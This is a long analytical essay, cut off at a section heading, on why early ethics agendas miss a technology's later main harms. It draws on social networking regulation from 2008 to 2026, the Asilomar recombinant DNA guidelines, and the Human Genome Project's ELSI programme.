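# Why early ethics agendas for a technology miss its eventual main harms

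## What counts as an ethics agenda and as a missed harm

An ethics agenda is the written list of concerns that a group with standing chooses to study, fund or regulate while a technology is new. Scientists, ethicists, officials and companies have drawn up such lists. The usual complaint is that these lists miss the harms that later matter most.

Social networking is a convenient first case because US attorneys general (chief legal officers) acted on it both early and late. On January 14, 2008, the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia announced an agreement with MySpace, then one of the most popular social networking sites. Their *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Safety* (2008) set four design goals: to keep underage users off the site, protect minors from inappropriate contact, protect them from inappropriate content, and give every user safety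 tools. MySpace agreed to stop adults from browsing for users under 18, remove links to pornographic sites, and set up a registry where parents could enter a child's email address to block the child from joining. None of the goals concerned how long children stayed on the site or what kept them there.

On August 26, 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general announced a proposed settlement with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for up to $17 billion over ten years. They had alleged that Meta built features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers and misled the public about the risks, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a default block between midnight and 6am. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion,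 and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The deal still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. It was reached in the second week of the trial, so it is not a finding that the features caused the harm.

The officials of 2008 were only partly wrong about which harms to address. Their first goal had been to keep underage children off the site. The states later also accused Meta of illegally collecting data from children under 13, and the settlement would require Meta to find and remove them.

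Some early ethics agendas can be expected to miss the harm that later stands out. The questions are how often this happens and whether their makers could have known better. *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security* (2014), a National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering study of how to spot ethical problems in advance, concluded that unanticipated outcomes are more the rule than the exception. For example, people had expected the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to be used mostly for accessing one university's computers from another. The study still recommended a systematic search, arguing that it would find more issues than no search and that the answers worked out for foreseen problems would help with unforeseen ones. So even a high rate of misses would not show that drawing up agendas is wasted effort.

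### From a voiced concern to a harm

A possible harm passes through several stages. Someone raises it, then a group with standing puts it on a list and ranks it against the other items. Funding or rules follow, and finally the harm either occurs or does not.

Suppose a new skin patch lets people go two days without sleep, and one possible harm is that employers come to expect their staff to wear it. Night-shift workers are the most likely to foresee this, but if nobody asks them and none of them speaks up, the concern is never voiced. Now suppose a warehouse worker does write to a newspaper about it, and the health ministry convenes a panel of heart and sleep specialists. The panel reads the letter but sets it aside because working conditions belong to another ministry, so the concern is public but not on any list of ethical issues.

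The panel might instead list pressure at work but rank it eleventh of twelve, because the specialists can estimate how many heart attacks to expect but have no such figure for pressure at work. Or the panel might rank it third, but the ministry then funds the best research proposals it receives, all of which come from cardiologists. Both cases are selection effects, meaning that the way people make the agenda favours certain concerns for reasons other than how much harm they threaten.

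Finally, suppose the concern survives all this and the ministry forbids employers to ask about the patch, and few do. Ten years later, a reviewer finds hardly any cases and concludes that the panel worried about nothing. This is the prevention effect, in which a successful precaution makes the original concern look mistaken.

The remedy depends on where a concern was lost. Consulting more night-shift workers would help if nobody had voiced the concern, but not if it was lost because a grant programme attracts only cardiologists.

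It also matters when people first voiced a concern, which can be well before any group writes an agenda. In May 1973 the journal *Medical World News* ran a long article headed "Human Genetic Engineering—No Brave New World but Brand New Medical Potentials". According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the German and American debates, the article was a response to disturbing suggestions already widely discussed by laypeople and scientists. Molecular biologists must therefore have known about these suggestions when they set their agenda over the next three years. A charge of negligence requires this kind of contemporary warning, meaning a documented public warning of the harm from before the agenda was settled.

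### Four grades of attention

A harm can receive four grades of attention in an agenda. It is excluded if the group that wrote the agenda deliberately ruled it out, and absent if the group did not mention it. It is listed if the group mentioned it without giving it rank or resources, and prioritised if the group gave it resources. An agenda misses a main harm if the harm is excluded or absent. A listed harm is a borderline case, because the group noticed it but did little about it. A prioritised harm counts as a hit even if the resources achieved little, because the question here is which harms the group attended to.

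The 2008 documents give examples of the upper grades. Contact between adults and children was prioritised, because MySpace promised an industry task force and the resources to develop tools for checking users' age and identity. Cyberbullying was listed, because it appears in the joint statement as an option in a drop-down menu for reporting images.

Excluding a harm from an agenda is easy to confuse with not mentioning it, but the two support different conclusions. If a group excluded a harm, someone in the group had thought of it, so the miss was a choice. Absence is weaker evidence, because it could mean that nobody thought of the harm, that someone did and judged it trivial, or that everyone took it to be another body's job. Absence is also harder to establish, since one overlooked paragraph in an appendix would disprove it.

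Searching a document for a keyword will not settle the grade either. Schrock and boyd (2008), in *Online Threats to Youth*, a draft research review for the MySpace task force, discussed depression at some length as a risk factor. Depressed teenagers more often reported online harassment and sexual solicitation, and were more likely to be heavy internet users. The allegation against Meta is the reverse, that heavy use leads to poor mental health. The 2008 review therefore discusses depression without listing it as a harm that a website might do. Schrock and boyd did say that the overlap of risk factors made it hard to untangle where the risk lay, which leaves open the possibility that heavy use harms mental health.

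### What makes a harm a main one

Critics can rank a technology's harms by deaths and injuries, the number of people affected, money lost, or the resulting laws and lawsuits. These measures often give different rankings, so a critic's judgment of an agenda can depend on which one they choose.

At the end of 2008 the task force delivered its final report, the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008). Its members concluded from the research that bullying and harassment, mostly by peers, were the most frequent threats minors faced, online and offline. If the number of people affected decides what the main harm was, the task force identified it, and within a year of the agreement. If lawsuits and money decide, compulsive use stands out by 2026, and the four goals of 2008 missed it. Both verdicts are correct on their own terms. (The first one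 carries a catch. Researchers can rank only the threats that somebody has surveyed, and a harm that nobody thought to count will never come out as the most frequent.)

Each measure of harm is biased in its own way. Counting deaths favours sudden harms with an obvious cause over slow ones. Counting the people affected can rank a mild nuisance to millions above a rare disaster. The amount of money paid depends on the defendant's wealth as well as on the damage. Laws and lawsuits are probably the most misleading of the four, because they reflect what people fought over, and fear can lead to a dispute even when there has been little injury. Schrock and boyd described the alarm about social networking sites as a moral panic, out of proportion to the number of incidents, yet it led to an agreement with 50 attorneys general. Someone who measured harm by legal action at the start of 2009 might well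 have named online predators as the main harm of social networking and concluded that the agenda had identified it correctly. Any judgement of an agenda therefore needs to specify a date as well as a measure.

### The agendas compared

The six agendas compared here span about half a century.

| Period | Technology | Who set the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–76 | Recombinant DNA (DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms) | Molecular biologists, then the US National Institutes of Health |
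| 1986–96 | Computing and the internet | Academics and professional bodies in computing, then the US Congress |
| From 1989 | Human genome sequencing | A programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) inside the Human Genome Project and on its budget |
| 2004–06 | Robotics | Roboticists and philosophers around the engineer Gianmarco Veruggio, who coined the word "roboethics" |
| 2008 | Social media | US state attorneys general and MySpace, then their task force |
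| From 2015 | Artificial intelligence | AI researchers, companies and nonprofit institutes |

The dates mark when people were writing the agenda, which in some cases took years. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025), a history of the American debate on genetic engineering, gives the sequence for recombinant DNA. Scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public. In 1974 leading molecular biologists published a letter calling for a voluntary pause in experiments. In February 1975 participants at a large meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to replace the pause with guidelines, and the National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976.

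The technology was not equally new in every row. *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (Brey, 2017) defined an emerging technology as one still largely in research and development, with few products in wide use. Recombinant DNA in 1973 fits that definition, but social networking in 2008 does not. Schrock and boyd cited a survey in which 58% of Americans aged 12 to 17 already had a profile. The difference affects how harshly to judge a miss, because a technology's effects are hard to know early on, when it is easy to change, and easier to know later, when it is hard to change. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. The attorneys general could have studied millions of users, while the biologists of 1973 had almost nothing to observe.

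An ethics agenda also doesn't represent a whole profession, so one can grade only what a particular group wrote down. Historians now treat the recombinant DNA debate as a defining episode, but *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) points out that most molecular biologists took no part in it. Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, refused for decades to discuss genetic engineering publicly.

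### Why the group's own document is the best evidence

Press coverage of the 2008 task force shows how much a summary can leave out. NetFamilyNews, a blog about children and the internet, collected headlines including the *New York Times*'s "Report Calls Online Threats to Children Overblown", the *Wall Street Journal*'s "Internet Child Safety Report Finds No Easy Technology Fix", and the *Financial Times*'s "Bullying biggest online threat to children". TIME's digest of the report, *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies*, suggested that the internet may be less dangerous than people think. All of these have some basis in the text, but the first finding in the task force's own summary is that sexual predation by adults "remains a concern", and the members asked for more research on sex offenders' activities on social network sites. A historian relying on the *Times* headline could easily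 conclude that the task force had dismissed the threat.

Accounts based on memory can also get details wrong. One story about recombinant DNA would strongly support the view that scientists narrowed the agenda early. In the summer of 1971, the biologist Paul Berg described a planned experiment to students at a summer school in Sicily. About eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such work at all, while Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards. The story comes from a 1978 book by the journalist John Lear. Cobb quotes it but found two errors in Lear's next few lines: Crick was never knighted, and the book Lear credited him with was not about the philosophy of science. Cobb still accepts that Crick sat through the evening in silence. Lear may also be right about Berg's preference, but that claim needs support from something written at the time.

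Even a carefully assembled archive can distort the history it records. In 1975, while the controversy over recombinant DNA was still going on, the historian Charles Weiner began collecting interviews, recordings and press cuttings about it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He hoped to dispel the myth that science is neutral and free of values. Leber argues that the collection helped create new myths by putting a local dispute over a Harvard laboratory at the centre of the national debate and making that dispute look larger than it was.

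Reputation can also make an agenda look narrower than the discussion behind it. People tend to remember the first, smaller Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, for laboratory safety, but *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that the participants also discussed the social and ethical implications of using viruses for genetic engineering. So if those questions were dropped, it happened after that meeting.

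Documents show what a group was willing to put its name to, which can reflect bargaining among its members. The 2008 task force had 29 member organisations, including Facebook, Google and MySpace. Its members warned that their report was not a consensus document and should be read together with the separate statements in the appendix. Published lists also seldom explain why an item was left out. Only letters, minutes and interviews can provide those reasons, and interviews are subject to all the problems of memory.

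## Recombinant DNA and the limits its organisers set

Molecular biologists discussed the social questions about recombinant DNA at the first Asilomar meeting in January 1973 but had dropped them by the end of that summer. The turning point was the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June, a closed meeting in New Hampshire. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported there that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford could cut DNA with an enzyme, join pieces from two sources and get bacteria to copy the result. Someone in the audience remarked that they could now put together any DNAs they wanted. Peterson (2010) writes in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that participants wanted to discuss both the hazards and the social implications. The chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, gave this discussion half an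 hour the next morning, after many people had left.

Singer and Söll then wrote to the presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine. Their letter, which *Science* published in September, dealt only with hazards. They warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

From then until 1976, most of the people who set the agenda either did this research or planned to. They decided which questions were open and chose the ones they could answer with laboratory rules. This selection effect did not require bad faith, because people who spend their days in laboratories will think first of what could go wrong there.

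### From a letter to a set of rules

The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford, who had already faced the problem in his own laboratory. Berg had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can make human cells in a dish cancerous, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and urged Berg to stop, because the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Berg eventually gave up the experiment. Most of the later rules addressed the same kind of danger, a harmful microbe that escapes from a laboratory and multiplies.

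In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. For experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for caution. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting of "involved scientists" to discuss the biohazards. Their call for a meeting largely determined who would attend the second Asilomar meeting and what they would discuss, seven months before it opened.

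Researchers kept to the pause. Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, reported that no violation came to light except in the Soviet Union. One company that sold DNA-cutting enzymes enclosed a notice telling customers not to use them for the deferred experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the experiments. The fear of an escape had a recent precedent, although it involved a natural virus. Smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

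Berg, Singer, David Baltimore, Sydney Brenner and Richard Roblin organised the conference of February 24–27, 1975. Their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* explained that they limited attendance and invited people the session chairs had chosen, people who did or were contemplating recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess its hazards. Of the 155 participants, 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media.

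Three working groups prepared papers in advance. Richard Novick chaired the group on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another and researchers use to carry genes. Donald Brown chaired the group on eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants, and Aaron Shatkin chaired the one on animal viruses. A separate session dealt with law and ethics, but there too one speaker talked about accidents. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, told the scientists that people they harmed could sue them and that the Department of Labor could regulate their laboratories as workplaces.

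The participants argued fiercely about the size of the risks, though they had almost no data. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it. The plasmid group had already sorted experiments into six classes, from those with insignificant hazards to those that nobody should do. The final statement reduced these to four levels of containment, plus a short list of experiments to defer.

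| Containment | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | Limited access, safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| Moderate | Copying primate DNA in bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside than outside, weakened bacteria |
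| High | Some work with highly dangerous pathogens | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The scheme combines physical and biological containment, because an engineered bacterium can harm the public only if it escapes the laboratory and then survives. Physical barriers, such as airlocks, make escape less likely. To reduce the chance of survival, Brenner proposed using bacteria and plasmids too weak to live outside. For the middle grade of biological containment, the NIH later required that no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the engineered DNA under conditions meant to mimic the outside world. If an accident released a billion such bacteria, about ten at most would maintain the DNA.

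The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and Brenner pressed for votes on it. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead under containment. Andrew Lewis, a virologist in Shatkin's group, had argued in a minority report that nobody should proceed without more data.

Turning the statement into rules took another 16 months. The NIH's advisory committee had fifteen members. *Gene Implantation*, by the radical scientists' group Science for the People, describes them all as biomedical research directors. The committee's draft of summer 1975 was laxer than the Asilomar statement, and 48 biologists signed a letter of protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, then put it before a broader panel that included two ethicists, two students and a judge, and invited groups such as Friends of the Earth to comment.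 This was more public involvement than many of the scientists wanted, but it came after they had settled the question.

The NIH guidelines of June 1976 set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. They also prohibited the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. They applied only to people who worked for the NIH or received its funding, which left private companies free to ignore them.

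### What the organisers left out

Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military use, as the historian Doogab Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. He excluded the first because its ethical and political complications might obscure the technical discussion of biohazards. Many people thought the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, had largely dealt with the problem of military use, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

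The organisers knew about the human questions. In 1972 Roblin had co-written an article in *Science* on gene therapy, the treatment of disease by altering the genes in a patient's cells. He and his co-author opposed trying it on patients for the foreseeable future, partly because nobody knew its side effects. In 1969 the Harvard biologists James Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith had isolated a single bacterial gene and used the occasion to warn the public about the manipulation of human genes. Shortly before the conference Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to ask about the moral and political implications. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* quotes his surviving letter. At least two of the five organisers therefore had such warnings at the time.

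The organisers also considered inviting people who would have raised such questions. Brown asked Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about the risks of hybrid organisms. Signer replied that he would rather discuss eugenics and who controls the direction of research, and he was not invited. Beckwith was invited but could not come. He suggested sending a postdoctoral researcher from Science for the People in his place, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior people.

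Members of the group, including Beckwith, instead sent the conference a protest, *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA* (Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues). They wrote that decisions of this kind required public participation and that molecular biologists could not regulate their own techniques wisely. They compared self-regulation to "asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes" (quoted in Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues, 2024, *A Conjunctural Analysis of the Origins of ‘Embedded ELSI’*). The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the biologists had paused some experiments while they looked into the dangers, and no tobacco company had ever stopped production to do the same. But it was apt about financial interests, to a degree that most people at Asilomar could not have known.

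Cohen had filed an invention disclosure with Stanford in June 1974, a month before the publication of the letter he signed calling for a pause. Stanford applied for a patent that November, naming Cohen and Boyer as inventors. Berg knew about the application before the conference. John Morrow, who had done one of the key experiments as Berg's student, wrote to him in January 1975 to object, and Stanford officials discussed the matter in Berg's office, including the option of abandoning the application. Yi reports that Berg feared publicity would derail the talks on safety. When Robert Helling, another collaborator on the experiments, asked Cohen about the patent at Asilomar, Cohen refused to discuss it.

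Baltimore did not mention ownership, so he gave no reason for leaving it out. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich quick if the news had come out. That seems right, and it means the agreement depended partly on most participants not knowing something relevant to it.

### The case for a narrow question

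The best defence of the organisers' narrow agenda is that it produced an agreement. The scientists at Asilomar had three and a half days and could barely agree on how dangerous their own experiments were. Had they also debated eugenics and the ownership of research, they might have agreed on nothing. Peterson adds that the leading researchers feared Congress would impose sweeping restrictions that would be hard to undo if disagreement over the broader issues held up the guidelines. Cobb likewise thinks that participants accepted reform because they expected government rules to be worse. The narrow agenda therefore served the researchers' interests as well as public safety, and nobody can tell from the record how much each motive mattered.

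Voluntary rules and containment also suited the question the organisers asked. Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories could do such work in 1975, so voluntary rules could reach nearly everyone. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, gives a deeper reason the rules succeeded. Anyone who wants to lift a precautionary ban has to study the danger without exposing people to it, and containment made this possible. Researchers could test weakened bacteria behind barriers, and the NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s as results came in. Guttinger argues that the same strategy fails for editing human embryos, because researchers cannot keep a child in containment for a lifetime to see whether an edit was safe.

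A single agreed text has a further advantage. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, describes the 1975 statement as a commitment by scientists to do certain things. The NIH could turn such a commitment into rules, whereas officials can do much less with a list of worries.

These reasons justify one narrow meeting, but they don't explain why nobody arranged a second one on the subjects Baltimore had set aside. The omission seems to have affected public debate too. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how human genetic engineering was central to American discussion at the start of the 1970s but faded after Asilomar, as people argued about escaped microbes and who should regulate research. The subject had returned by 1982, when a presidential commission reported on it, and the NIH's committee was reviewing gene therapy proposals before the first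 approved trial began in 1990.

### What happened to the concerns

Laboratory escapes, the concern that got nearly all the attention, have caused very little known illness. Peterson found that work resumed in 1976 without any incidents of material escaping. A few laboratory workers have infected themselves through needle pricks or splashes with engineered strains of vaccinia, the virus used in smallpox vaccine, so Baltimore's 2017 statement that no danger had ever materialised is slightly too strong, but no outbreak followed. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether COVID-19, the large disputed case, came from a laboratory, though in 2023 almost all of them assessed that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* describes the fears of 1975 as greatly overstated, although effective precautions would have produced the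 same record.

The organisers relied on a treaty to deal with weapons, but the Soviet Union, which had signed it, was already breaking it. It had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved. Soviet scientists later made antibiotic-resistant strains of plague and anthrax, which is close to the first type of experiment that Berg's letter had asked everyone to defer. There are no known deaths from an engineered weapon. The anthrax that leaked from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people, but it was an ordinary strain. A session on weapons at Asilomar is unlikely to have exposed the programme, because the people who knew about it had strong reasons to keep quiet.

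The patent earned Stanford and the University of California more than $250 million. Whether it did any harm is disputed, because Stanford licensed the technique widely. Commercial pressure did strain the safety rules, however. In early 1977 a UCSF team racing to clone the gene for insulin used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers carried on for some weeks after learning of the breach, though they later destroyed the clones. Genentech, the company Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the restrictions by building its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying natural DNA. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who found that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". By leaving ownership off the agenda, the organisers had also left out a reason why people might break the rules they did write. (Regulation helped business as well. Scheffler (2025), in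 *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston made the commercial industry possible there.)

People have died in gene therapy trials. Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with an engineered virus. The trial's lead scientist had founded a company that stood to profit from the work. In trials in Paris and London that began around the same time, five of 20 boys with a severe immune deficiency developed leukaemia after the virus carrying the new gene switched on a cancer gene, and one of them died. Pollack had feared in 1971 that viral DNA could cause cancer, but these patients developed it from a treatment rather than a laboratory escape.

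More recent cases include four boys who died in 2020 and 2021 after a trial for a muscle disease, and two teenagers with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving an approved product. In November 2026 the trade publication Fierce Biotech, citing Chinese state media, reported that China had dismissed two researchers over a child's death in a gene-editing study. Gene therapy has also saved lives, including those of most of the boys in Paris and London.

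The deaths are hard to blame on the agenda of 1975. The NIH committee that Berg and his colleagues had asked for reviewed and approved the Pennsylvania trial in 1995. Gelsinger died in that trial even though the concern had official standing and resources by then.

The same is true of edited embryos. In 2015 a group including Baltimore and Berg, two of the organisers of Asilomar, publicly opposed altering human genes in ways that children would inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Nobody has publicly reported an illness that the editing caused. The case stands out for the condemnation and legal action that followed, and it went ahead despite the group's clear warning.

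Herbicide-resistant weeds are a different kind of miss, because the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 were thinking about organisms that escape, and this harm came from crops that people planted on purpose. In 1996 farmers began planting crops engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Many sprayed it year after year, and the weeds that happened to tolerate it spread. More than 50 species now have resistant populations. Engineered crops are only part of the cause, since the first resistant weed appeared in Australian fields without them. Still, by the area of land affected, this is probably the most widespread physical harm on the list. Environmental groups warned about it around 1990, 15 years after Asilomar but before regulators approved the crops.

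### Did the narrow agenda cause the later disputes?

The most developed critique of Asilomar is *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), published in Issues in Science and Technology by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, scholars of science and society. They argue that scientists at Asilomar reduced the question to the risks they knew best, so everyone else had to defer to them. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." They say the participants did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks. On their account, the public reopened all the questions Asilomar had excluded during the long fight over genetically modified crops. That fight included wrecked test plots, boycotts and a case at the World Trade Organization.

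The first half of the argument fits the record well. The letters, the invitations and Baltimore's opening remarks all show the question narrowing, and nobody outside the field had a say until Fredrickson's panel met in 1976. The claim about crops is harder to support. The NIH did consider the risk early on, since its guidelines prohibited release, though it later relaxed the rule. European consumers also had another reason for distrust, because the first large shipments of modified soya arrived in 1996, months after the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. A broader meeting in 1975 might have produced better rules for crops, but it could not have settled a dispute with farmers and shoppers who had not yet seen the product.

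The critics also want a wider range of people to help set the agenda. That remedy has since been partly tested.

### A wider invitation in 2025

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the engineer Drew Endy, with the Science History Institute in Philadelphia, brought about 300 people from 25 countries to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar". They included social scientists, officials, artists, critics of the industry and members of Indigenous groups, and one in five was a younger researcher. The meeting covered five themes: pathogens and biological weapons, artificial intelligence in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and the public's part in the technology's future. Over the next three months participants drafted statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of the attendees endorsed.

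The wider group did take up several concerns that had been excluded or barely mentioned in 1975. One entreaty condemns biological weapons, another proposes ways to evaluate the hazards of releasing organisms, and others deal with ownership and community control.

Yet Cobb, who took part, reports that participants did not debate human genetic engineering. They also did not discuss gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population and could wipe out mosquitoes in a region, although critics of gene drives were present. They hardly discussed gain-of-function research, in which virologists alter viruses to learn how dangerous they could become, although the organisers had specifically raised it. Cobb suggests that the meeting's focus on applications may have pushed this research aside, because it has no commercial use. Human embryo editing had already had its own series of international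 summits, so some participants may have thought it was being dealt with, as people had thought about biological weapons in 1975.

One meeting with no comparison group shows little about invitations in general. At this one, the variety of participants changed which concerns were lost but did not prevent losses. It also had a drawback. Making Science Public points out that those who signed an entreaty were asking others to act and had promised nothing themselves, so regulators had no commitment to turn into rules. Despite the broader guest list, civil society groups disputed the meeting's democratic legitimacy while it was under way, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

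The table grades the agenda of 1973–76, taking the letters, the conference and the NIH guidelines together.

| Concern | Attention in 1973–76 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Escape of engineered microbes from laboratories | Prioritised | A few infected laboratory workers, no confirmed outbreak |
| Biological weapons | Excluded | Secret Soviet programme, no known deaths from an engineered weapon |
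| Gene therapy | Excluded, as part of human genetic engineering | Deaths from 1999 onwards, alongside lives saved |
| Inherited changes to human genes | Excluded, as part of human genetic engineering | Three children born from edited embryos, long-term effects unknown |
| Commercial ownership | Absent, though Berg knew of the patent application | Large royalties, pressure on the safety rules |
| Deliberate release of engineered organisms | Set aside at Asilomar, then prohibited by the NIH | Decades of disputes and lawsuits over modified crops |
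| Herbicide-resistant weeds | Absent | More than 50 species with glyphosate-resistant populations |

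## The Human Genome Project and ethics paid for by the science

The leaders of the Human Genome Project did nearly the opposite of the organisers of Asilomar by inviting social questions and paying people to study them. The international project ran from 1990 to 2003 and aimed to map and sequence all of human DNA. Its two American sponsors, the NIH and the Department of Energy, expected it to cost about $3 billion, and they spent part of that money on research into its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). Lawyers, philosophers and sociologists therefore had far more say than in 1975. But this arrangement had a different selection effect, because the sponsors were paying the people who examined their project and could decide how far the examination went.

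### How the set-aside worked

James Watson announced the plan in October 1988, at the press conference about his appointment as head of the NIH's genome office. Juengst (1996), a bioethicist who ran the NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994, recalled in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that Watson acted on his own authority, in answer to a reporter's question. Juengst wrote that the announcement surprised the congressional committee that funded the NIH as much as it surprised the biologists. The Department of Energy followed after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989.

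The NIH's genome centre initially set aside 3% of its budget for ethics research. It raised this to 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy gave 3%. By the end of fiscal 1999, the genome centre, by then an institute, had spent more than $58 million and the department $18.2 million, according to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022). These were large sums for bioethics but very small by the standards of genomics. Juengst noted that the programme had paid out just over $10 million by 1993, about as much as one genome researcher, Eric Lander, received that year.

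Most of the money went to research grants. Scholars proposed projects, outside experts scored them, and an advisory council then reviewed them. A working group under the psychologist Nancy Wexler suggested topics and set up task forces on policy. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, objected that only people trained to write grant applications could influence an agenda made this way. Nearly $900,000 of the first grants went to eight white men in universities and policy institutes.

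People still disagree about Watson's motives. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group and fell out with the NIH, reported Watson saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". People who had worked closely with him told Hanna that he truly believed in the research. He pressed for the appointment of Jonathan Beckwith, the Harvard biologist whose substitute the Asilomar organisers had turned away and who was also sceptical of the genome project. Watson is unlikely to have done this if he wanted only a harmless committee.

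The programme's firmest limit was that it could not study whether the genome project's money would do more good elsewhere. Juengst acknowledged that it took the value of genome research for granted and asked how to do it responsibly. George Annas and Sherman Elias, who received early grants, thought this unremarkable, because nobody would trust a project's own assessment of its importance. They had a point, but the programme was also hiring many of the scholars best placed to raise the question from outside. When asked about the project's effect on research, Lander said it was much more likely to distort bioethics than molecular biology.

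### Nine topics and four priorities

In 1990 the NIH invited proposals on nine topics. A workshop in January 1991 set four priorities: when and how to introduce new genetic tests into medicine, how to keep genetic information private, how to prevent discrimination by employers and insurers, and how the project might change ideas of disease, normality and humanity.

| Research topic in 1990 | Among the priorities of 1991? |
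|---|---|
| Fairness in insurance, employment, criminal justice, education, adoption and the military | Yes, for insurers and employers |
| Psychological and social responses to a person's genetic information | No |
| Privacy and confidentiality, including ownership, control and consent | Yes |
| Genetic counselling and the various kinds of testing | Partly, under new tests |
| Reproductive decisions | No |
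| Introduction of genetics into medical practice | Yes |
| Past misuses of genetics, especially eugenics | No |
| Commercialisation, including patents and access to data | No |
| Philosophical questions, such as what counts as a disease | Yes |

The first six topics and the first three priorities mostly concern what a person with a test result, or that person's doctor, insurer or employer, may do with it. (Juengst's list of four priorities has education in place of the question about disease and normality, but the other three match.) Hanna described this focus as "a civil liberties orientation" and argued that a more diverse working group might have added intellectual property, scientists' conflicts of interest and commercial influence on research to the agenda.

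The 1990 list included commerce, but Robert Cook-Deegan, a member of the working group, told Hanna that the group had assumed other staff at the genome centre were dealing with it. The first big policy dispute to come out of the project was then about commerce. The NIH tried to patent gene fragments, and Watson clashed with its director, Bernadine Healy, over patents and possible conflicts of interest. The quarrel contributed to his resignation in 1992.

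Two official studies from 1988, before Watson's announcement, allow a rough check on whether the source of the money caused the gap. According to Juengst, their chief concerns were commercialisation, discrimination, and pressure on people's choices about testing. Discrimination and testing became priorities once the project was paying for the ethics work, but commercialisation did not. This fits the suspicion that a funder steers attention away from its own conduct, but it fits Cook-Deegan's more ordinary explanation just as well.

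### The dispute of 1996

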